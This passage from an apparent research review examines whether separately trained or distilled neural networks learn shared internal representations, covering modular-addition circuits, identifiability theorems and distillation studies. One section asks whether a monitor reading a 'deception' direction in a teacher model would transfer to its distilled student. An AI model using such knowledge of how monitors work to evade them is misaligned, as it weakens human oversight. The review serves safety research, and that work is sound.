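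and similarly for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum. The attention mechanism can do the multiplication.

Zhong and colleagues found a different solution in networks whose attention was fixed. The pizza algorithm starts with the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which requires only addition. An ordinary twelve-hour clock, with angles measured from 12, shows how it works:

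| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Angle of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 = 1 | 0° and 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 180° and 210° | 195° | 0.97 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 30° and 210° | none | 0 |

All the pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on one line through the centre. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives 30° in each case (390° is the same as 30°), which is the position of 1. The network doubles the angle approximately with absolute values, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values. The resulting score is

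$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7, so the algorithm can't add them. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

In one network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from each main circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula. With a single circle, this network was right only 33% of the time. Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of learned attention and the width of the network. Networks tended towards the clock as attention grew stronger and towards the pizza as width increased. Some seemed to combine the two. Many used neither, as only 34% of the one-layer transformers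 and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles.

### One scheme or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one scheme. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining remainders that each narrow down the answer. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

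A prime such as 59 can't be split up in this way, but a network can do something similar with approximate groups of numbers. In all the architectures that McCracken and colleagues studied, most neurons in the first layer responded roughly according to

$$\cos(wa + \phi) + \cos(wb + \phi').$$

Such a neuron is active when the answer lies in a certain stretch of its circle. Neurons with another frequency order the numbers differently around the circle, so they are active for a different set of answers. Only the correct answer scores highly at every frequency. The researchers prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear result grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the counts in trained networks fit this prediction.

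They describe the scheme as a template that different circuits can carry out, much as programmers can write the same search algorithm with different data structures. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the supposed clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm in practice. They analyzed all the neurons with the same frequency as a group, using their values before the nonlinear function. In both kinds of network, including Zhong and colleagues' published examples, the inputs formed a disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. Hundreds of trained networks showed the same pattern.

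A third design, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of adding them, produced a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A linear map can flatten this torus into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues place both shapes in one family.

This makes it doubtful that learned attention produces a true clock. But Zhong and colleagues had also found that the score for the correct answer depended strongly on $a-b$ in their pizza example and only weakly in their clock example. A common shape in the first layer does not explain this difference by itself. Whether the two networks run "the same algorithm" therefore depends on the level of detail, as in Sun and Toneva's definition of equivalence. A broader template covers more networks but reveals less about each one.

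### One family of solutions, different members

Modular addition belongs to a larger class of tasks. A group is a set of operations that one can combine to get another operation in the set, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine two operations in seven such groups. They proposed that the networks all use one algorithm:

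1. Turn the operations $a$ and $b$ into matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them, which gives $\rho(ab)$, the matrix for the combined operation.
3. Give each possible answer $c$ the score $\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$, which is highest when $c = ab$.

Each group has a fixed list of irreducible representations, which are the basic ways to turn its operations into matrices. The clock is the special case for modular addition, where the matrices are rotations, each frequency gives a different set of them, and the score is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$.

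A network can use any selection from the list. Across 50 seeds, networks trained on rearrangements of five objects usually learned two sets of matrices, but some learned more, and the selection varied. The two most common sets consisted of 1×1 and 4×4 matrices, and no network learned the 6×6 set. Networks did not always prefer simpler matrices or learn them in order of size. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that universality holds in a weak sense but not a strong one, because all the networks draw on one family of solutions, but one can't predict exactly which features a given network will learn.

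Later work disputes the weak claim as well. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) recreated the same experimental setup. According to McCracken and colleagues, it found that the networks rely on cosets, which are particular subsets of a group, such as all the rearrangements that move the first object to third place. A network can identify the answer by combining many facts about which cosets contain it, without multiplying matrices. Chughtai and colleagues had supported their account by removing parts of the network and checking that performance changed as predicted, so even this kind of evidence may fit more than one algorithm. The variation between seeds is less open to dispute, since it also appears in the networks' output scores.

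This variation can make interpretability work harder to reuse. The main circles in Zhong and colleagues' pizza network had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. A probe for the frequency-17 circle would find nothing in a network that had learned three other frequencies, although the same explanation would apply to both networks. The induction result for the language models Pythia and Mamba is similar, because the two architectures use the same method but implement it with different components.

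### The same picture from different parts

Networks with identical outputs can differ even more than this. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull or a butterfly. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. Because there are so few inputs, one can display any neuron's activation across all the points as another picture.

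Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose images they liked and the software made random changes to the networks behind them. Kumar and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent to train new networks, which produced nearly identical pictures. In the evolved skull network, many neurons corresponded to sensible parts of the design, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained skull network, neurons showed irregular patches, and changing a weight tended to distort the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because it mixes up concepts that should be separate.

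The trained network is effectively a student of the evolved one, since it was trained on that network's output at every point. It matched this output everywhere but did not develop the same internal organisation. However, these networks are tiny, each draws only one picture, and the two training methods are very different, so the experiment can't show how often two large models trained by gradient descent differ in this way. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large models also have fractured representations.

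### What a successful swap proves

A successful swap shows that the connecting map can extract enough information from the sender's activations for the receiver to do the task on the inputs tested. It does not show what that information is, as networks A and D illustrate.

A swap also doesn't reveal whether two networks use the same algorithm. A clock network and a pizza network with the same frequencies could exchange their circles of numbers, because each would then add the numbers in its own way. A swap between two pizza networks with entirely different frequencies would fail, even though both use the same algorithm. Cosines of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the 59 numbers, so a linear map can't predict one network's circles from the other's.

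A stitch trained and tested on the same few classes can succeed even when the sender is noise. A false match is much less likely if one learns the map from general text, freezes it, and then uses it to transfer a probe or steering vector that was not part of its training. The test inputs should also separate properties that usually occur together, such as hooves and grass for networks A and D.

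## Theoretical reasons to expect convergence, and their limits

Measurements show how similar existing models are, but predicting the similarity of models that no one has compared also requires a reason for them to be similar. Researchers have proposed several reasons, from informal arguments about what training favours to theorems about simplified networks. Some single out one solution, while others only narrow the range of possible solutions. They also differ in whether they cover features that rarely affect the training loss, and these may include the features safety researchers care about most.

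### Three selective pressures

Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures that could push networks towards the same representation. One is described by their multitask scaling hypothesis, which says that general models have fewer ways to differ because each task rules out some representations, leaving fewer that are good enough for many tasks than for a few. For example, a network that must identify hoofed animals has to encode hooves, and one that must also identify striped animals has to encode stripes too. Huh and colleagues also treat each training example as a further constraint and count next-token prediction as a diverse set of tasks.

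The premise is plausible, but a smaller set of solutions can still be large. Networks A, B and C from the animal example solve the same tasks because their later weights undo the rotation or the stretch, so no additional task could distinguish them. The argument is also weak for rare features. If a feature matters for one token in a million and lowers the loss there by 1, leaving it out raises the average loss by 0.000001, so models with and without it would both count as competent.

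The capacity hypothesis assumes that there is a best representation and that it is roughly the same for different training objectives. Two small networks may be unable to express it and may learn different approximations, whereas two large networks are more likely to reach it. But if there are many equally good optima, a larger network can express more of them, and capacity alone could make networks less alike. The hypothesis also gives a reason to expect networks to share rare features, since a network at the true optimum would encode everything that lowers the loss even slightly. But real networks fall short of the optimum, and the hypothesis gives no reason to expect two of them to omit the same features.

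Huh and colleagues recognise that a model with a billion parameters could learn an overly complicated representation of its own. In response, they propose the simplicity bias hypothesis, which is that training favours simple solutions, and more strongly in bigger models. The bias can come from an explicit penalty such as weight decay, which keeps weights small, or from the training process itself.

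A bias toward simplicity leads networks to one solution only if a single solution is the simplest. Braun and colleagues' two-layer linear networks nearly meet this condition, because their smallest-weight solutions all have the same geometry. The networks that draw a skull are a reason for caution, because gradient descent reproduced the picture with a much messier internal organisation than the evolved network had. The bias also works against learning rare features, since dropping one makes a network simpler and barely affects its performance.

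*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* adds that all three pressures explain why similarity might grow, but not why there is any to begin with. Huh and colleagues come closest to an answer with their idealised world, where images and descriptions correspond one to one and similarity equals pointwise mutual information, up to a constant. Similarity takes this form because a network there learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random, and it does this best when the dot product of two representations matches the log odds that the pair occurred close together. These odds are the same for images and descriptions, so a network trained on images and one trained on descriptions arrive at the same kernel and, up to rotation, the same representation.

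This argument does yield a single solution, and in principle it covers rare events too. But it depends on unlimited data, perfect training and the one-to-one correspondence. With real data, a network would get few examples of the rare pairs and gain little from representing them correctly.

### Why identical outputs imply a linear map

A theorem from 2021 by Roeder and coauthors gives a more precise version of the idea that a demanding task determines the representation. It applies to models of the form

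$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)},$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's final representation of the input, with $M$ dimensions, and $g(y)$ is a learned vector for each possible output. GPT-style language models have this form, and so do many image classifiers. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, give a proof along these lines:

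1. Choose a reference output $y_0$ and compare the other outputs with it. The denominator cancels, which leaves
$$\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big).$$
2. If a second model $(f', g')$ gives every output the same probability, the right-hand side must be the same for both models, for every $x$ and $y$.
3. Pick $M$ outputs whose difference vectors $g(y)-g(y_0)$ are linearly independent, and make these vectors the columns of a matrix $L$. Build $L'$ from the second model with the same outputs. Then $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$.
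4. Since $L$ is invertible,
$$f(x) = (L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top f'(x) = A\,f'(x),$$
with the same matrix $A$ for every input.
5. The vectors $f(x)$ span all $M$ dimensions, so $A$ must be invertible too.

The third and fifth steps require sufficiently varied outputs and inputs, which researchers call the diversity condition. A model needs at least $M+1$ possible outputs to meet it. GPT-2 has enough because it can output about 50,000 different tokens and has far fewer dimensions. A classifier with 10 classes and 512 neurons in its final layer has too few outputs.

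This property is called linear identifiability, and it is a much stronger conclusion than the three pressures support. If $f'(x)$ is a sum of feature directions $d_i$ with strengths $s_i$, then $f(x)$ is the sum of the directions $Ad_i$ with the same strengths. Every feature in one model therefore has a counterpart in the other. This includes rare features, because the two models must agree on every probability, however small.

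This conclusion still allows the geometry to differ, as it does between A and C, because the matrix $A$ can stretch some directions more than others. It holds only for inputs in the data, so it cannot distinguish hooves from grass if the two always appear together. It also covers only the final representation and assumes both models have the same number of dimensions there. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem.

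### When the outputs only nearly match

Two trained models almost never give identical probabilities. The usual measure of the remaining difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p'(y \mid x)},$$

averaged over inputs. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while their representations remain far from any linear relationship.

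For example, a classifier with a two-dimensional final layer could have output vectors for cat, dog, truck and ship that all have length $\rho$ and point in different directions around a circle, in that order. Each image's representation is closest in direction to the vector for its label. In a second model, the dog and truck vectors swap places, and so do the representations of dog and truck images. A linear map can rotate, stretch or flip the circle, but it can't change which labels are next to each other, so it can't turn one model's representations into the other's.

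Lengthening the output vectors makes both models more confident in the same labels, and their probabilities converge, but their representations don't change. In a simulation of this kind, raising $\rho$ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two representations perfectly, never rose above 0.001.

The difference between the models survives in the probabilities of unlikely outputs. Suppose that they give these probabilities for a photograph of a cat:

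| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.999 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| Model 2 | 0.999 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |

Suppose two classifiers each give the correct label a probability of 0.999. One gives "dog" 0.0009 and "truck" 0.0001, and the other reverses these two values. The KL divergence between their outputs is only about 0.0018, and it falls to about 0.0000018 if both wrong labels become a thousand times less likely. In either case, one model rates dog nine times as likely as truck, and the other does the reverse. A feature that mainly affects such comparisons can therefore differ between models with almost no effect on loss.

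To get a guarantee back, Nielsen and colleagues use a distance that gives unlikely outputs as much weight as likely ones. Its main component, for an output $y$, is

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{\psi(y)}-\frac{\log p'(y \mid x)}{\psi'(y)}\right]},$$

where $\psi(y)$ is the standard deviation over inputs of $\log p(y \mid x)-\log p(y_0 \mid x)$ in the first model, and $\psi'(y)$ is the same for the second. The full distance is the largest of several terms like this one, including terms that compare outputs for a fixed input. If it is at most $\epsilon$, a measure of how dissimilar the representations are, after suitable linear maps, is at most $2M\epsilon$. A dissimilarity of 1 means no similarity at all, so for a representation with 1,000 dimensions the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.0005.

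*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) derives a guarantee from a simpler distance, the root mean squared difference between the two models' logits after centring them to average zero. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities. For the cat photograph, the distance is about 3.1, however unlikely the two wrong answers are. A small logit distance guarantees a high mean canonical correlation, but the guarantee weakens when the logits vary little along one of the representation's dimensions. A feature that is active on few inputs produces little variation, so this guarantee is also weakest for rare features.

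A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance if no probability falls below some minimum $\tau$. The squared logit distance is then at most $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. The bound therefore guarantees a logit distance of 1 or less only if the KL divergence is below about 0.00000004. A better proof would not improve the bound much, because its dependence on $\tau$ is close to the best possible. This matters for distillation, which commonly minimises a KL divergence.

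The evidence from trained networks is more mixed than the theorem. In the 2025 study, Nielsen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a two-dimensional final layer from different starting points. In one network, the cluster of truck images lay between cars and ships, and in another, between cars and horses. The two networks had almost equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean canonical correlation of just 0.55. However, their KL divergence was about 1.1, so the example shows that labels can be arranged differently, but not that this happens when outputs are nearly identical. A two-dimensional final layer also packs the labels unusually tightly.

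Nielsen and colleagues trained small classifiers on points in a plane, using hidden layers of 16 to 256 neurons and 20 seeds for each setting. They kept the networks with over 90% accuracy. As width increased, the networks' output distributions became closer to one another under the new distance, and their representations became more similar. The final representation had two dimensions at every width, so the chance effect that inflates CKA in wide layers does not explain the increase in similarity. This somewhat supports the capacity hypothesis, though the task was very simple.

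### What the training procedure selects

Even identical outputs leave the linear map $A$ undetermined. Shi and colleagues study what determines it in a linear autoencoder, a network that encodes its inputs with one matrix and reconstructs them with another. With a single hidden neuron, an encoding weight $e$ and a decoding weight $w$, perfect reconstruction requires only that $ew=1$. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, $e^2$ and $w^2$ change at the same rate. Their difference $c=e^2-w^2$ therefore never changes, and training ends at

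$$e^2 = \frac{c+\sqrt{c^2+4}}{2}.$$

If an autoencoder with one encoder weight $e$ and one decoder weight $w$ starts training at $e=2$ and $w=0$, it ends with $e\approx 2.06$. If both weights start at 0.1, it ends with $e=1$. In a larger autoencoder, the starting weights determine how much the representation stretches in each direction. Two runs with different starting weights therefore produce different distances between the same inputs, no matter how much data they receive, although they represent the same subspace. Weight decay removes this difference by penalising $e^2+w^2$, which is smallest, among weights that reconstruct the input exactly, when both are 1.

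Experiments confirmed this for the autoencoder. Without any penalty, none of the 48 pairs of runs at each finite sample size agreed closely on neighbours, distances or CKA. With weight decay, they agreed reliably from 4,096 samples onwards. But when image classifiers with a linear final stage were each trained on 250,000 images, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours even without weight decay. Shi and colleagues had predicted that this agreement would be unreliable, although their theorem leaves the question open. The starting weights still affected distances in these networks.

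The training objective can also make a difference. Shi and colleagues consider two contrastive losses, both of which train a network to place related inputs close together. In a simplified setting that matches Huh and colleagues' idealised learner, one loss (InfoNCE) recovers the true squared distances $D$, and the other (the spectral contrastive loss) recovers

$$2\big(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\big),$$

where $t$ is a constant that determines how sharply the probability of being related falls with distance. At $t=0.5$, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The order is the same, so neighbours match perfectly, but CKA stays below 1 even with unlimited data. Huh and colleagues' derivation of a single kernel therefore depends on which contrastive loss one chooses.

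In tests of the simplified setting, 94 of 96 pairs agreed on the complete order of distances among eight inputs after training on about 17 billion examples each. The result did not extend to real image networks, where all 64 pairs with different losses disagreed even on which inputs were neighbours after training on 500,000 images.

### A proof of perfect agreement

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, show that ordinary training noise can also select a common solution. Their networks multiply the input by a series of matrices and contain no nonlinear functions:

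$$M^O\,W_D\cdots W_1\,M^I x.$$

Training adjusts the $W$ matrices, while $M^I$ and $M^O$ stay fixed and represent the rest of a larger network. Two such networks can differ in width, depth and fixed matrices. They can also receive different versions of the same data, $Z_Ax$ and $Z_Bx$, where $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ are any invertible matrices. These two versions are a simple model of two modalities.

Most solutions with the lowest loss have representations that do not match, since inserting any invertible matrix between two layers, followed by its inverse, changes the representation but not the output. But stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from small batches, and with a small step size this approximately adds the average squared size of the gradient to the loss. Among solutions with equal loss, this extra term selects those whose representations match, up to rotation and overall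 scale, between any layer of one network and any layer of the other.

Weight decay prevents this agreement, although it produces agreement in Shi and colleagues' autoencoder. The two results are compatible because the autoencoders all receive the same kind of data. Suppose two networks, each with two layers, are trained to detect hooves and stripes, and the stripes signal is nine times as strong in the first network's input as in the second's. With weight decay, stripes end up three times as strong as hooves in the first network's hidden layer, so the two networks' geometries differ. If the gradient term replaces weight decay, both properties are equally strong in both hidden layers.

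The proof needs strong assumptions. Both networks must predict the same labels, the remaining errors must be independent of the input, and training must reach a global minimum. Transforming the labels or giving extra information to only one network destroys the agreement. The model is also far from practice. All its layers match perfectly because the intermediate layers do hardly any meaningful computation, whereas real networks transform their input substantially from layer to layer.

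Ziyin and Chuang conclude that their mechanism differs from the three that Huh and colleagues propose (task generality, model capacity and simplicity bias), because all the competing solutions compute the same function with the same capacity. It does differ from the first two. It differs less clearly from simplicity bias, since Huh and colleagues include in that category preferences that training introduces without an explicit penalty.

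### Shared structure in the data

Convergence might also come from the data. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated artificial languages from grammars that expand abstract symbols step by step into more specific ones and finally into tokens. Two languages shared the upper, more abstract rules but had different lower rules and tokens, much as translations share a meaning but use different words.

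The best possible next-token predictor first works up the hierarchy to infer the abstract symbols, then works back down to predict the token. If successive layers carry out these steps, translations should have the most similar representations in the middle layers. The representations should never be identical, because the network still needs the low-level details to predict the next token. Transformers trained on these languages showed this pattern, even when a separate network was trained on each language. The similarity was stronger when the languages shared more levels.

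This theory explains why networks share structure and predicts that the match will be only partial. It also makes a new prediction, that the representations of a sentence and its translation should be more similar after subtracting from each layer the part that a linear map can predict from the previous layer. Doshi and colleagues confirmed this in pretrained language models. However, a transformer with too little training data learns only the lower-level rules, because it learns the abstract levels that two languages share last.

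According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, the information about a physical system that matters far away is, for most systems, much smaller than a full description. For example, predicting what a container of gas will do to its surroundings requires its temperature and pressure but not the position of every molecule. Wentworth also proposed that a wide variety of learning systems will use roughly the same summaries, and that these are also the concepts people use.

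Wentworth and David Lorell later gave conditions under which two systems' summaries must correspond. Consider a long series of flips of a biased coin, split into two halves. Once you know the bias, the halves are independent, meaning that knowing one half doesn't help you predict the other. You can also estimate the bias well from either half. Suppose one system's summary $S$ makes the halves independent in this way, and another system has a summary $T$ that you can calculate exactly from either half alone. Then, once $S$ is known, the value of $T$ from the first half is independent of its value from the second. But the two values are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so $S$ determines $T$. If both summaries have both properties, each determines the other.

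This yields a single solution in terms of information, but $T$ could be a complicated nonlinear function of $S$, so the two systems need not share feature directions. The argument also applies only to information that appears in several places, which excludes a password that occurs once in a document or a lie that only one sentence gives away. A network might still need to encode such information, but this argument gives no reason to expect another network to do the same. It also doesn't show that training produces summaries with these properties.

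*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) examines how far similar behaviour determines a system's internal states. A transducer is a machine with hidden states that receives actions and produces outputs at random. Different transducers can behave identically. For example, one can alternate between 0 and 1 using two states, and another using four. If nothing restricts how transducers work, two of them can behave identically without sharing even an approximate internal structure.

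The answer changes for the smallest possible linear transducers, whose states are vectors that each action and output transform linearly. If two of these behave similarly enough, a map relates their states with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. Linear identifiability lacks this kind of robustness under the KL divergence. However, the error also depends on the particular behaviour, and the result assumes that networks contain transducers of the smallest possible size. Cifuentes knows of no experiment that has found linear transducers in the hidden layers of modern models.

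### Whether the endpoint is reality

Several philosophical replies from 2026 accept that models share structure but doubt that the structure belongs to reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* separates five claims: that shared structure exists, that it is growing, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it represents reality at the most fundamental level. It defends the first and rejects the last.

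One of its objections is that representations can converge even for things that do not exist. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" both lie close to the words for "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons probably lie close to pictures of serpents, but there are no dragons for these representations to match. Another is that representations can converge for properties that depend on the observer. The same lukewarm water feels cold to a warmed hand and hot to a cooled one, so models could agree perfectly about "hot" and "cold" without having found anything fundamental.

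These objections are convincing against the fifth claim, but Huh and colleagues mostly make a weaker one. They write of a *statistical model* of reality, and in a footnote they suggest that the platonic reality could be the distribution of observations. A model of that distribution would include dragons, because people write about and draw them. But they also compare their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth, which suggests the stronger claim.

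*The Concept of Representation in ML* also considers ways to solve the disjunction problem, which similar kernels leave unsolved. One philosophical tradition appeals to function, holding that a state represents whatever it evolved to indicate. This creates a problem for systems without an evolutionary history, such as Donald Davidson's imaginary Swampman, an exact copy of a person created by lightning. Nicholas Shea answers that learning can also give a system's internal states functions, once those states reliably help it succeed.

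On this view, one must examine how later parts of a network use a state and whether that use helps the network perform its task. The paper recommends mechanistic interpretability for this. For the animal classifiers, the test would be whether later layers use a neuron to recognise horses in stables as well as on grass.

*Reality and Practice* proposes a different endpoint, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. It argues that Huh and colleagues' mathematics concerns only relations between representations and the statistics of what occurs together, so it does not require the platonic interpretation. On this view, categories are useful compressions that people develop through shared practices, and physical constraints on those practices connect what people see with what they say. Models would then converge on a system of use that keeps changing, and two equally capable models trained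 on text from different decades could differ because people's use of the same words had changed.

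## The argument from convergence to a distilled student's concepts

Suppose that researchers have found a direction for deception in a large model and built a monitor that reads it. The developer then distils this model into a smaller student, and nobody has looked inside the student yet. The case for assuming that the student has the same concept rests on four premises:

1. Separately trained capable models share many features.
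2. A student is at least as close to its teacher as two such models are to each other.
3. The concept of interest is of the widely shared kind.
4. A shared feature plays the same role in both models.

Modest doubts about each premise compound. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all four would hold only 41% of the time. But some uses of the argument need only the first three. A monitor that reads a concept can work even if the student uses that concept differently than the teacher does. An explanation of how the teacher decides to deceive applies to the student only if the fourth premise also holds.

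### From many shared features to a particular one

Match rates are often low, which is an objection to the first premise. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, notes that even SAEs for the same model often share fewer than half of their features. Low match rates may therefore reflect the SAEs more than the models.

A shared dictionary avoids this problem. Ognev and colleagues also ran their frozen-dictionary test on each of their four original models, using a dictionary trained on the other three. On average, the shared dictionary explained 98% as much variance as an SAE trained on the held-out model alone. The figure was 97% for Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different kind of attention in three quarters of its blocks.

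This supports the claim about "many features", but an investigator usually cares about one particular feature. Ognev and colleagues also searched their dictionary for latents matching concepts from 13 families that earlier interpretability work had reported. A latent passed only if it responded to the concept in all four models and its strongest activations on new text confirmed that meaning. Most candidates failed, some because they tracked a related topic instead. The models may still encode those concepts in another form, but a dictionary can fit several models well without containing a clean shared latent for a given concept.

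### Is a student closer to its teacher than a stranger would be?

There are good reasons to expect a distilled student's concepts to resemble its teacher's. Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's outputs, and the two often share training data. They may also be derived from the same model, which can make the resemblance very detailed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes students trained on the outputs of a teacher with an added steering vector. The students learned to behave as if they had the same vector, and the changes in their later layers pointed in a similar direction to the teacher's. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), the teacher and student are copies of one frozen model and the student can learn only a single added vector, so all their other features are the same from the start.

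But a student's starting weights need not come from its teacher. DeepSeek made several small reasoning models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples prepared with a much larger teacher, its own model R1. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four of the original models and applied them unchanged to the students. Although the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by about 31° to 35°, the AUROC on the main test set changed by at most 0.011. The students had clearly kept something from the original models, but the experiment does not show what they share with R1.

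Imperfect output matching is a more general problem, and it can occur even when the student has ample capacity and many examples. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that a small network for handwritten digits, an easy task, agreed with a student of the same architecture on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a larger network and a student of the same architecture agreed on fewer than 80%, even when the student also trained on synthetic images. With an ensemble of five networks as the teacher, the best training recipe reached 86% agreement.

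In a control experiment, students of a different, independently trained teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as closely as that teacher's own students did. Much of the agreement therefore came from networks being right about the same images.

The main obstacle was optimisation. In a simpler experiment with two identical networks, the student matched the teacher on only 79% of its *training* images after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Agreement approached 100% when the student started more than a third of the way from random weights to the teacher's finished weights. Starting from the teacher's original random weights raised CKA slightly but left test agreement at 77%.

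These results weaken the case that distillation makes a student especially similar to its teacher, but they do not refute the premise, which requires only that a student be *as* close to its teacher as a separately trained model would be. Disagreement on outputs also does not necessarily mean that the representations are very different. In the same experiment, teacher and student disagreed on 23% of test images, yet the CKA between them was between 0.88 and 0.95. Without a comparison to ordinary training, we can't tell whether distillation raised the CKA.

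Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, made that comparison by training pairs of students, one on the teacher's outputs and one on the original labels. Among image classifiers, the distilled student had the higher CKA with the teacher, especially when it trained on a small fraction of the teacher's data. Among small language models, the distilled student's CKA was often lower than the label-trained student's. Training a language model to match its teacher's outputs therefore does not reliably make the two more alike internally, at least by this measure. The paper also revised part of the 2021 account. Across dataset sizes, students that agreed more with their teacher tended to gain more accuracy from distillation, though agreement never reached 100%.

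*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) studied larger language models, using students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation raised the smallest models' average scores by up to 10%. On mathematics problems, though, a student's accuracy had no significant correlation with how often it gave the teacher's answer, and accurate students did not always reproduce the teacher's reasoning. The evidence about reasoning is weaker than the evidence about answers because the paper compared reasoning using BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words. A student that took the same steps as the teacher in different words would score poorly.

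Students may also see a narrower set of inputs. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, describe distillation as Bayesian inference, in which the teacher supplies a prior over the student's parameters $\theta$:

$$\pi(\theta) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{n} f\big(p_S(x_i;\theta);\, p_T(x_i)\big).$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's predictions, and $f$ is highest when they agree. The product covers only the $n$ training inputs, so the student gets no direct training signal about a concept that never affects the teacher's predictions on them. Language models have a further problem, because the student often trains on fixed text but must later continue text it wrote itself. Still, a student can generalise well beyond its training inputs, as Hinton and colleagues' student did with the digit 3.

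### How much fits into a narrower student

Students usually have fewer neurons per layer than their teachers, so they may not have room for every feature. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, estimate the minimum width they need. If each feature is absent with probability $\alpha$, they calculate that a layer of $d$ neurons can hold about $d \cdot g(\alpha)$ features, where

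$$g(\alpha) = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

The theorem assumes that the hidden layer is the main bottleneck and that the student keeps the most important features. The total importance of the features that don't fit then sets a minimum for the distillation loss.

They counted about 28,700 active SAE latents in a middle layer of Pythia-410M, each inactive about 99.2% of the time. By their formula, one neuron can support about 27 such features, so a student would need about 1,065 neurons per layer to hold them all, close to the teacher's 1,024. A student with 128 neurons per layer would have room for 3,446 features and lose the other 88%.

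Sarkar and Deka then distilled the model into five students of different widths. As predicted, wider students matched the teacher better, with the remaining KL divergence falling from 1.32 per token at 128 neurons to 0.59 at 1,024. They also trained probes for six broad concepts, including French, sports and legal text. The probes' accuracy changed by an average of only 1.3 percentage points between the teacher and the narrowest student.

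A student can apparently lose thousands of fine-grained features and keep the broad ones. But this loss was predicted from SAE statistics, and the researchers did not check which features had disappeared. Width also can't explain why the student as wide as its teacher still had a divergence of 0.59, which is far too large for the guarantees that Nielsen and colleagues derived from KL divergence to apply.

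### The selection problem

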